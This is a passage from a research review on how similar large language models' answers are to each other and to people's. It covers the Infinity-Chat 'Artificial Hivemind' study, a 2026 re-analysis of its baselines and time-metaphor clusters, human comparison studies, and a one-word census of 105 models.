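| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.871 |

For all four models, answers from the same model are more similar to each other than to any other model's answers, but the size of the gap varies a good deal. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 come from companies in different countries, yet their answers are more alike than those of Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, are to each other (0.776). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers are less similar to the other models'. OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen models that Alibaba offers as a service tended to have high similarity scores even with models outside their own families. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output as possible reasons, but the companies do not publish enough about their training to confirm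 either.

Different models sometimes use exactly the same wording. When asked to describe a range of slim, boldly designed iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models, qwen-max and qwen-plus, both gave "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Although the mottos are the more striking match, they are weaker evidence of similarity across the industry because both models come from Alibaba and may share much of their training.

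### Counting the models behind the closest answers

An average over all pairs can hide a tight group of near-identical answers, so the group added a third measure. For each question it works as follows:

1. Pool the 50 answers from each of the 25 models, which makes 1,250.
2. Find the 50 answers in the pool that are most similar to each other.
3. Count how many different models produced them.

If each model gave a distinct kind of answer, the closest 50 answers would all come from one model and the count would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the expected count for the opposite case, where answers carry no trace of the model that produced them. The closest 50 would then be a random draw from the pool, and each model would have about a 12.5% chance of contributing none of them. The expected count would therefore be 87.5% of 25, or 21.9.

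Jiang and colleagues found an average of about 8 models in the 50 places, and more than 10 for some questions. Any one model has enough answers to fill all 50, and most of these models repeat themselves heavily, so a count of 8 means that answers from several models are about as similar to each other as one model's own repetitions.

However, the measure covers only the closest 4% of the pool. The 25 models are also not independent, since six are Qwen models and four derive from Meta's Llama 3 family. Eight models in the closest group could represent eight companies or only three or four, so a count by company would be more informative.

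### The "Artificial Hivemind" claim

The name covers both a model's repetition of itself and its similarity to other models. Jiang and colleagues worry more about similarity between models, because it makes asking another model a weaker remedy for repetition. Some developers combine several models in an ensemble to get a wider range of answers. Others train new models on the output of several existing ones, because training on the output of just one is known to narrow what the new model produces. Both methods assume that the models differ. If they don't, developers will overestimate the variety in their training data and may pass the same narrow range on to new models.

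Jiang and colleagues' larger concern is that users who keep seeing the same ideas may come to think and write more alike, and that dominant, often Western, expressions may crowd out others. They cite other researchers' evidence that writing and brainstorming have changed since ChatGPT appeared, but their own study measures only the models. They don't establish why the models' answers are similar, but list pretraining data, later training, memorisation and contamination as possible causes.

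Jiang and colleagues' measurements only partly support the point about second models. A GPT-4o user who asks again gets answers with a mean cosine similarity of 0.882 to the earlier ones. Switching to DeepSeek-V3 lowers that to 0.814, and switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers it to 0.751. The choice of second model therefore matters, but cosine similarity does not measure how many new ideas the user would get. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may miss some of the creative variation in answers, and that English questions from WildChat may not represent other languages and cultures.

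### Who has reused the questions

Other researchers soon adopted the collection, but their methods differ, so only some of the results can be compared. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* uses the same 100 questions, sampling settings and OpenAI embeddings to compare successive training stages of four models. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the original answers of 43 models to 50 of the questions. Similarity scores from both studies are on the same scale as the original scores.

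Similarity scores from different embedding networks are not comparable. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* uses Infinity-Chat and NoveltyBench to test whether the language in which a model reasons affects the variety of its answers, but it computes similarity with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, use the same Qwen network and 24 other measures. They drew 300 questions from the full collection, balanced across the six categories, and removed instructions such as "write in bullet points", which would make answers look alike whatever the model. They also reused 500 pairs of answers from the part of Infinity-Chat for which Jiang and colleagues had collected 31,250 human ratings.

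Two further studies use the questions to test ways of making answers more varied. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) includes Infinity-Chat among five sets of tasks. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) assigns personas to models and uses five of the 100 questions. Unlike the original study, it also checks whether each answer is valid and rates its quality from 1 to 5. With the plain question, 95% of answers were judged valid, compared with 12% in a condition labelled gibberish.

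## What similarity should be compared with: the 2026 re-analysis and human comparison groups

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of random pairs of answers, mostly to different questions. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University objected that almost any set of sensible answers looks uniform by that comparison. They used the original answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and collected new ones from 15 mostly newer models. They wanted to find out how much of the measured similarity comes simply from answering the same question, and did not try to settle whether models' answers are too alike.

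### A baseline from the same question

One published example of an unrelated pair is a blurb for a religion called the Next Exodus Society and a 100-word answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. The two texts share no subject, vocabulary or format. The median cosine similarity for such pairs was about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8. Two answers to the same question will score above that median if both are in the right language, keep to the subject and read like a chat assistant's, so a higher score is weak evidence that models have converged.

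Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between two answers to the same question that express different ideas. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another might compare it to a thief stealing hours. The researchers used two methods to decide which answers express different ideas.

The first method used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points, to group the answers to each of 50 questions by their embeddings, then paired answers from different groups. On 34 of the questions, HDBSCAN found fewer than three groups, found more than ten, or left over half the answers ungrouped, so another algorithm, set to find five groups, replaced it. The median cosine similarity between answers in different groups was 0.723, and it stayed between 0.715 and 0.728 when the second algorithm was set to find three or eight groups. This method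 can put answers that share an idea into different groups because their wording differs, and pairing those answers would raise the baseline.

In the second method, Claude Fable 5, which had written none of the answers, read 100 answers to each of 15 questions and assigned each answer to one core idea, without using the embeddings. The median cosine similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.703, close to the first result.

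| Answers to the same question | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by embedding group (50 questions) | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by label (15 questions) | 54% | 20% |
| Original result with min-p sampling | 81% | 61.2% |

So between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold. The original answers still pass it 1.9 times as often as the first baseline and 3.1 times as often as the second. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore accept that some convergence is real, though less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

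Those two factors are rough. They use the 61.2% from the min-p run, and the 79% from ordinary sampling would raise them to about 2.5 and 4. But two differences between the measurements could inflate the factors. Jiang and colleagues' percentages count averages over one model's answers, while the baseline counts single pairs from a pool of 43 models, which vary more than averages. Two answers from one model also share that model's style. A gap remains even without a threshold, because most of the original within-model averages were above 0.8, roughly 0.1 higher than the medians for different ideas.

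The baseline weakens the claim that different models give similar answers more than it weakens the claim that a single model repeats itself. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 in the original study, so the least similar pairs of models scored about the same as two different ideas. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.751, were only 0.03 to 0.05 above that level. The comparison is loose because the sets of models and questions are not identical, but it suggests much less convergence between models than repetition within them.

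The baseline also varies by question, from 0.26 to 0.90 under the first method. On 11 of the 50 questions, answers from different groups typically scored above 0.8. A single threshold for all questions will therefore miss convergence on some and falsely indicate it on others.

Cosine similarity is not very good at recognising a shared idea. When one pair of answers was labelled as having the same idea and another as having different ideas, it scored the first pair higher about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). That fits the human study by Qiu and colleagues, in which embeddings of whole answers captured content only partially and hardly captured form.

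The baseline contains only model answers, so any writing style that models share would also raise the similarity of answers with different ideas. Style alone seems to add almost nothing when the subjects differ, since pairs of answers to different questions scored 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. It may add more when the subject is the same, but only human answers could show how much. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three questions from crowdworkers, but suspected that models had written most of the submissions and did not use them.

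### The time metaphors

The best-known figure in the original paper plots the embeddings of 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, one for time as a river and one for time as a weaver. Such a plot uses principal component analysis to show only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained, those two directions held only 18% of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of it.

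The 2026 re-analysis then ran three clustering methods on vectors with far more dimensions. At their main settings, the methods found 4, 5 and more than 40 groups in the same original answers. These counts differ too much to tell us much about the number of ideas. On random subsets of 15 models, two of the three methods found between one and three groups, so clustering alone is not strong evidence against the original description.

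Reading the answers gives a clearer result. Claude Fable 5 recorded everything that each answer compared time to:

| Image | New answers (750, from 15 models) | Original answers (2,150, from 43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several images. The weaver is a minor image in both sets, and the river is far more common than any other image. The answers also contain dozens of images rarer than these four, including a candle, a train, a maze and a tape player.

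Much of that variety comes from a few models that list options. In the new set, only five of the 15 models ever offered several metaphors in one answer. Three Google models did so more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's five models never did. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in these multi-metaphor answers. Among the new answers that gave a single metaphor, the thief accounted for 5.2%, the weaver 3.9% and the sculptor 3.6%. In the original set, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long brainstorming lists that supplied over a third of all recorded images. Without that model, the number of different images falls from 144 to 78 and the weaver's share falls to 1.5%.

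A separate run of Claude Fable 5 that saw only the answers agreed with the labels on the main image for all 100 new answers and 96 of the 100 original answers it checked. But the same model did both the labelling and the checking, and people labelled only 15 answers, as worked examples. The 43 models also differ from the 25 in the plot, so the weaver image could have been more common among the answers that Jiang and colleagues plotted.

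If the labels are right, the original description understated how similar the answers were, since one image dominates instead of two. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers are concentrated, but they argue that the shape of the distribution matters for the remedy. Rare images already appear in response to an ordinary request, so a better prompt might make them more common. This argument would be more convincing if every model produced some of the rare images, but they did not test whether every model does.

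Answers about time are also unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues chose time and eleven other subjects before collecting any answers, then had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in 100 answers about each. The most common idea was the main one in 72% of the answers about change, 68% about time and 63% about the internet, but only 24% about hope and 23% about nature. The time example therefore shows far more repetition than most of these subjects produce.

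Even if 80% of answers about time use a river, this may not be a fault of the models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and people asked to complete "as busy as a" would often give the same word. To tell whether models exaggerate a human habit or reproduce it, we would need to know how many of 750 people would write about a river.

### Eight models among the closest fifty answers

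The count of source models has the same problem. The average of about 8 models lies between 1, for fully separate models, and about 22, for full mixing. Jiang and colleagues gave only the lower reference point, although 8 is closer to it than to the upper one. Neither extreme is a realistic expectation. The useful comparison would be the count for 25 writers who really differ from each other, but nobody knows that count. On a question with an obvious answer, it might well exceed 8.

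The count can also be low when models are very alike. Suppose 24 of 25 models give closely similar answers to a question, and the other model returns the same sentence 50 times. Those 50 copies are the closest group, so the count is 1 despite the similarity among the other 24 models.

### Diversity within models, between models and in the pool

Schaeffer and colleagues separate two sources of variety with a method from ecology, where researchers distinguish the variety of species within each forest plot from the differences between plots. Diversity within models is how varied one model's answers are, averaged over the models. Pooled diversity is how varied all the models' answers are when combined. Diversity between models is how far apart the models' typical answers are.

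One of their measures is Rao's quadratic entropy, written Q. It is the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of answers, counting each answer's pairing with itself. If every model gives the same number of answers, and diversity between models is the spread of the models' average vectors, the parts add up exactly:

Q (pool) = Q (within models) + Q (between models)

The pairs of models that each name a tree four times, from the start of this report, show how it works. Let different trees count as 1 and identical trees as 0:

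| Model A and model B | Within | Between | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| all oak; all maple | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the same four trees each | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| four trees each, none shared | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

In the second row, the between-model part is 0, as it should be for interchangeable models, whereas the plain cross-model average gave them a similarity of only 0.25. The between-model values still need careful reading, because they also depend on how much each model's own answers vary. The models do not overlap in either the first or the third row, yet the values are 0.5 and 0.125. When each model's own answers vary more, the differences between models make up a smaller part of the total.

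For the new metaphors, averaged over the twelve subjects, Q was 0.191 within models and 0.341 in the pool. The difference of 0.150, about 44% of the total, is the between-model part. These models are therefore far from interchangeable in the embedding space, though part of the between-model difference may be stylistic. The within-model value converts to a mean cosine similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, which matches what Jiang and colleagues found in older models.

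### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues argued that model developers need to preserve diversity in training, because min-p sampling left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, and that the original study never tested a change in training. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity at all. Some of them reanalyzed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected and found no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between the two.

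So they tested the prompt instead. They compared "Write a metaphor about" each subject with five rewordings, collecting 50 answers per model each time. The rewordings were:

- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable one without clichés
- a request for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery
- an instruction to consider what most models would write and choose something else

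Averaged over the subjects, all five instructions raised diversity within models and in the pool. The poet instruction had the largest effect, raising pooled Q from 0.341 to 0.443. A second measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions the answers spread across by applying the effective-number formula to each direction's share of the variation. The poet instruction raised it from 43.7 to 120.2 in the pool. Longer answers can't explain the gain, because the poet answers were about 26% shorter than the ordinary ones.

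The reworded prompts mostly spread out each model's own answers and hardly increased diversity between models. A version of Q that compares the directions of the models' average vectors fell by 3% to 12% under four of the five rewordings. The effective rank of the averages rose, but only from 6.5 to 8.1 under the poet instruction.

More spread need not mean more ideas, so Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label answers to the ordinary request and to the poet and "choose something else" versions:

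| | Ordinary request | Poet | Choose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of classified answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

The most common idea appeared less often, but the change in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. This agrees with NoveltyBench, where a system prompt asking for unique answers only slightly increased the number of distinct answers.

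However, the labelling was poorly suited to detecting new ideas, because it counted an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 sampled answers expressed it. If a prompt produced ten new ideas with nine answers each, none of them would count. The share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. These answers could be new ideas or just odd variations. Schaeffer and colleagues say their method can't separate the two, and they did not measure quality.

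The test shows that changing the prompt can shift the similarity scores on which the original argument relied. A company can also add such an instruction to its product so that users don't have to. But the test doesn't show whether the poet instruction produces more good metaphors.

### What Jiang and colleagues revised

Jiang and colleagues posted a new version of their paper on October 6, 2026, nine days after the re-analysis appeared. Several of the passages that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise now read differently:

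- The earlier text said that the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters". The new one calls them "two primary visual clusters", which limits the claim to what the plot shows.
- The caption to the similarity chart now states that the comparison with answers to other questions is "not a matched baseline".
- The earlier text said that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". The new version softens this conclusion.

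With these changes, Jiang and colleagues concede the main point about the baseline, but the paper's central claim is the same. It still describes a secondary cluster around the weaver, although only 3.3% of the original project's answers were labeled as using that image. It also still compares its figure of about 8 source models among the closest 50 answers with only the lower reference point. In their discussion of limitations, Jiang and colleagues allow that dividing the answers into river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression. They have not added a set of human answers.

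### People taking creativity tests

Other researchers have compared models with people, though on different questions. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used three tests that psychologists had designed for people:

- Alternative uses: list creative uses for a common object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers.
- Word chains: start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 words.
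- Unrelated words: list ten nouns that have as little to do with each other as possible.

They chose these tests because the answers have a fixed format. Models' stories might look alike just because models often use certain constructions, but style can have little effect on a list of ten nouns.

They recruited 114 fluent English speakers through Prolific and paid them at a rate of $15 an hour. They removed 12 who had answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks, which left 102. For the main comparison they used seven models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, so that no two shared a maker. The measure was 1 minus the cosine between two respondents' answers, where higher means more different:

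| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were more alike than the people's on all three tests. But individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, slightly more original on two tests and slightly less on the word chains.

Format still affected the first test, where the models tended to write longer phrases than people. Wenger and Kenett adjusted the instructions until the lengths roughly matched, then repeated the analysis with one-word uses only. The scores became 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. They conclude that content explains the gap. A clear gap does remain, but it is about half the original size (0.142 instead of 0.279). Differences in form may therefore have produced a good part of the original gap, though reducing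 the answers to single words also removes some of their content.

Asking for creativity narrowed the gap but did not close it. A system prompt that demanded bold, original answers and promised $200 for the highest score raised the models' figure on alternative uses from 0.459 to 0.576. A prompt telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so any unusual instruction may move models slightly away from their default answers.

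Crowdworkers who secretly used a chatbot would make the human answers more alike, which would shrink the measured gap between humans and models. To check for this, Wenger and Kenett compared their participants' answers with answers that earlier researchers had collected in person in about 2022, before chatbots were common. Their participants' answers were more varied than the earlier ones on two tests and slightly less varied on the alternative uses test, so heavy chatbot use seems unlikely. Schaeffer and colleagues' failed pilot suggests that the same kind of recruitment has since become much harder.

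The comparison is fair in one important respect, because it compares different models with different people. On tasks that call for originality, the seven models' answers resembled each other more than people's answers did. However, seven models make only 21 pairs, and all seven date from 2024 or earlier. The tasks, such as listing ten unrelated nouns, are also very different from what users usually ask for, such as a birthday message. People might write birthday messages that are nearly as alike as the models' messages.

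### Volunteers in thirteen languages

More ordinary requests appear in OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers around the world wrote to train chat assistants. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took 30 requests in each of 13 languages, each with replies from at least three volunteers. They collected 50 answers to each request from 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used the same sampling settings and embedding network as Jiang and colleagues.

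| Two answers to the same request, from | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| one model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
| two different people | 0.657 |

The first and last rows compare one model with several people, because no volunteer was asked to answer the same request twice. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that a person hears from many people but may consult only one model. The second and third rows are a more even comparison. They differ by 0.093, and the gap appears in 12 of the 13 languages.

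Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than the people's were. The eight exceptions all involve Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two very small models whose answers outside English often broke down into incoherent text. Incoherent text, like any other noise, lowers embedding similarity and so counts as diversity. The same problem may partly explain why Basque was the one language in which people's answers were more alike than the models', since it is among the three languages that the models translated into worst.

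Length is a more serious problem. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the volunteers' 585, and long answers to the same request may resemble each other because they include the same points. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and used a different embedding network to recalculate the gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and people's answers. The gap fell only slightly, from 0.143 to 0.134. But the cut shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the volunteers', so the check mostly compared the openings of models' answers with complete human answers. They did not repeat it for pairs of different models, which would have been a more even comparison.

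Reasoning text also affects that comparison. Five of the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Davey and colleagues included that reasoning when they measured similarity. These five models appear in 100 of the 253 pairs. People's replies contain no such text, and a reader would not normally count it as part of the answer.

The volunteers' replies show how people answer the kinds of requests that assistants receive, which the creativity tests can't. But there are only about three replies per request, too few to estimate how often people would choose a particular idea, such as the river. For one-word answers, Parikh could use published counts of what people name in a category. The languages are also hard to rank because volunteers wrote the requests separately in each one and the topics differ.

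Davey and colleagues also found that models repeated themselves more, relative to people, in languages they handled better. They measured ability by having the models translate about 1,000 sentences from English. When the ability score was one standard deviation higher, the gap between models and people was about 0.04 wider. This result held in three embedding spaces and persisted after they removed the cases in which models often answered in the wrong language, so such answers do not fully explain it. They did not change any model's ability experimentally, so some other feature of training could cause both the higher ability and the greater repetition.

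The human figure of 0.657 is below the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for models' answers with different ideas, although some of the human replies must have shared ideas. Both studies used the same embedding network. The gap may exist because models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, in which case the stricter baseline would be too high. But the requests, languages and answer lengths all differ, so the gap of about 0.05 could easily have another cause. Testing this explanation would require human answers to the Infinity-Chat questions, at lengths similar to the models'.

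## The One-Word Census: exact matching of short answers from 105 models

Much of the argument over Infinity-Chat is about when two long answers count as the same. Parikh, at Cornell Tech, avoided that problem by asking only for single words, which a program can compare exactly. The One-Word Census therefore needs no embeddings, classifier or model judge. It can't measure tone, style or structure, but its counts are much harder to dispute.

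### The requests and the models

The third version of the census appeared in October 2026 and has 96 requests. Ninety-five name a category, such as a tree, a cheese, a car brand or a vice, and the other is "Pick a word." Every request ends with "Reply with one word only." Parikh sent each one eight times to each model, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. The 105 models include current assistants such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, older ones back to GPT-3.5, small open models, and some tuned to take on personas. Three models have results for only 31 of the requests. The census has 78,348 usable answers.

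Before counting, software converts each reply to lower case, removes punctuation and keeps only the last word, so "A common color is blue." becomes "blue". It also merges plurals with singulars and treats variants such as "T-rex" and "tyrannosaurus" as one answer.

A pilot study shows why Parikh chose such short answers. When the models could answer freely, an embedding measure ranked Baidu's Ernie 4.5 as the model with the most unusual content, but its answers stood out only because of their length and formatting. In the one-word test, Ernie 4.5 is more conventional than most of the other models.

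Three Claude models tested in the study also helped run it, build the analysis and edit the paper. This is a conflict of interest, but exact matching gives them less influence over the scores than they would have as judges. The transcripts and scripts are public, so anyone can recompute the figures.

### Scoring an answer in bits

The main score is surprisal, which measures how unlikely a model's answer is among the answers of all the other models. Leaving out the model's own answers stops it from making its own choices look common. For an answer a:

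surprisal(a) = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers to the request, and V is the number of different answers, including any that only the scored model gave. Adding 1 to n keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer.

The pool for "Pick a word" has 816 answers and 122 different words, with "serendipity" appearing 372 times and "apple" 44 times. If a new model from outside the panel took the test, its answers would score as follows:

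- "serendipity": −log₂(373 / 938) = 1.33 bits
- "apple": −log₂(45 / 938) = 4.38 bits
- a word that no other model gave: −log₂(1 / 939) = 9.87 bits

A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means that its answers are half as likely on average. A few rare answers can raise the score considerably. If the new model answered "serendipity" six times and the same unheard-of word twice, its average for this request would be 3.47 bits instead of 1.33. The score also doesn't depend on whether an answer is valid, so a word that doesn't fit the category scores as highly as an original one that does.

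Three other scores help to explain where a model's surprisal comes from:

- Modal avoidance is the share of its answers that differ from the most common answer in the category.
- The novel rate is the share of its answers that no other model gave.
- Self-distinctness is the number of different answers it gives to a request, divided by the number of runs. A model that gives the same answer in all eight runs has a self-distinctness of 12.5%.

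### How concentrated the answers are

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer makes up at least 80% of the pool. The Sahara accounts for 99% of deserts, Zeus for 96% of gods, hammer for 95% of tools, and oak for 95% of trees. In the median category, the most common answer makes up 58%. At the low end, honesty is the most common virtue at 23%, and no reptile, sound or smell exceeds 30%.

Some of this is unsurprising, since few deserts are as famous as the Sahara. The answers to "Pick a word" are harder to explain, because almost any English word would do. "Serendipity" leads with 46%, followed by "apple" with only about 5%, then "ephemeral", "hello" and "lantern".

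Answers are more concentrated among the 87 models from major American, Chinese and enterprise developers than among the other 18, so small and unusual models do not cause the concentration. The average modal share is 64% in the first group and 56% in the second. "Serendipity" makes up 49% of the first group's answers to the open request and 28% of the second group's.

Parikh also found that models don't just choose the words that occur most often in text. The modal answer is the word most frequent in text, among those the models gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but it makes up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" makes up 92%. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in text frequency among the 122 words in its pool. Choosing among the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would produce the modal answer 12% of the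 time on average, compared with 63% for the models.

Word frequency has some influence, since more frequent words tend to get more answers within a category (an average correlation of 0.30). The frequency list covers how often "carrot" appears in text, but not how often text gives a carrot as an example of a vegetable, so the test doesn't rule out that models favor the examples they have seen most often.

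### Other answer formats

The one-word limit might push models towards the obvious choice, so Parikh dropped it and counted the first answer each reply settled on. Oak still made up about 95% of tree answers and apple about 84% of fruit answers, while rose fell from 93% to 85% of flower answers. The limit therefore does not create the strongest modes.

The one-word limit matters more for categories whose members are people's names. With the limit, Picasso makes up 59% of the painter answers, but without it the most common answer is Vincent van Gogh. The limit also changes how the models rank. Their distinctiveness in free replies has a correlation of only 0.58 with their surprisal in one-word replies. The pooled results therefore carry over to ordinary conversation better than an individual model's score does.

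Software that uses language models often requests answers in a data format such as JSON. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated an earlier version of the census with an instruction to reply in JSON. The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all 31 requests in that version, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits.

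The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly made the existing top answers more common. XML had a similar effect, but two other data formats, YAML and CSV, had no reliable effect on the average. Asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Structure alone therefore can't explain JSON's effect. Parikh suspects that it comes mainly from training models to use software tools, which typically communicate in JSON or XML, but the experiment did not vary the training.

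### From Phi-4 to Claude Opus 4.5

Average surprisal runs from 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are eleven of the 105 models:

| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Modal avoidance | Novel rate | Self-distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 32% | 62% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 | 61% | 16% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 8% | 45% |
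| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 55% | 7% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.51 | 56% | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.99 | 51% | 1% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 41% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.19 | 26% | 0% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 0% | 15% |

About a third of Phi-4's answers are unique to it, a far larger share than for any other model. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found 15 valid, including "pectolite" for a mineral and "chrysanthemum" for a flower. Most of the others did not fit the category, as with "barometer" for a type of weather. The sample is small, but it suggests that errors account for a noticeable part of Phi-4's lead.

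Persona-tuned and community-tuned models average 2.50 bits, and small open models average 2.33. The major American developers' models average 1.54 and the Chinese developers' 1.59, so country of origin makes little difference. Of the 105 models, 27 never gave an answer that no other model gave.

Small differences in rank mean little because the margins of error overlap, but the two ends of the list are stable. Parikh rescored the models against 200 random panels of 15 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always came last or close to it. Removing each model's relatives from its comparison pool hardly changed the order. The scores in bits do depend on the panel, which includes whatever models the hosting service offered, regardless of how many people use them.

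### Steady preferences and wide sampling

Two models can avoid the obvious answer equally often but differ in how varied their answers are. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM-2 have almost the same modal avoidance, but Llama tends to repeat the same less common answers (19% self-distinctness), while WizardLM-2 gives a wide range (50%).

Temperature 0 should separate a model's steady preferences from the variety that comes from sampling, because the model always gives its most likely answer. In the re-run, WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, dropping to the bottom of the list, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3.23 to 2.03. Phi-4 fell from 5.30 to 3.32 but stayed in first place, so some of its unusual answers are also its most likely ones.

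The test doesn't work for Claude Fable 5, which gave "mango" for a fruit as consistently as "gouda" for a cheese. The 47 models whose services ignored the temperature setting include every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

Parikh therefore added a score based only on each model's most frequent answer in each category. Claude Fable 5 scores 1.81 bits and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 1.08, so their difference comes from which answers they give most often. Sampling still has some effect on this score. WizardLM-2 scores 1.95, twice its score at temperature 0, probably because its eight answers are often too spread out to show which one is most likely.

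In the JSON study, Parikh checked for chance results by retesting 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given an answer other than the modal one, asking 20 more times in each case. The median probability of getting that answer again was 90%, so most of these preferences were real. However, requesting JSON significantly changed the answers in 53% of the cases, and in 29% the model switched to the modal answer. GPT-5.6 Terra gave "mango" all 20 times in chat and "apple" all 20 times in JSON, while Claude Fable 5 still gave "mango" in 19 of its 20 JSON replies.

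Reasoning before answering also makes models more conventional. For 25 models with optional reasoning, average surprisal was 1.54 bits at default settings and 2.10 with reasoning turned off. Low scores therefore partly reflect how companies configure their models.

### The shared second choice

When models avoid the most common answer, they often choose the same alternative. Mango makes up 77% of the fruits other than apple, so even Claude Fable 5's steady preference for it is the usual second choice. Four other categories are more concentrated still:

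| Most common answer | Most common alternative | Alternative's share of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edison | Tesla | 95% |
| ketchup | mustard | 91% |
| Nike | Apple | 89% |
| carrot | broccoli | 83% |

Some of these shares could come from only a few models. Carrot makes up 92% of the 828 vegetable answers, which leaves about 66, and about 55 of those are broccoli. Seven models that said "broccoli" in all eight runs would be enough to account for those. Parikh also gives no comparable figure for people, who may well think of Tesla after Edison too.

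A second result does not depend on those few categories. For each model, Parikh calculated what share of the different answers it gave outside the mode were the second or third most common in the pool. The share was 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 18% for Phi-4. A model with high modal avoidance can therefore still give very common answers.

Related models also share particular rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar other model was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from how often and how far each model departs from the most common answer. None of the 5,460 individual pairs stood out, but 96 requests give too few rare answers for a test of individual pairs to detect much.

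Asking for something unusual mostly replaces the favourite answer with a new one. When Parikh asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit", they gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the ordinary request. But 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so the effective number of fruits was below 5. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, describes a similar result from an informal experiment by Cody Collier, in which 65 models told to avoid the obvious answer tended to agree on the next one.

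Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. How much that matters depends on the category. Three answers drawn at random from the pool will all be "oak" about 86% of the time. In a category where the most common answer has the median share of 58%, all three will be that answer only about 20% of the time.

### Comparison with people's first answers

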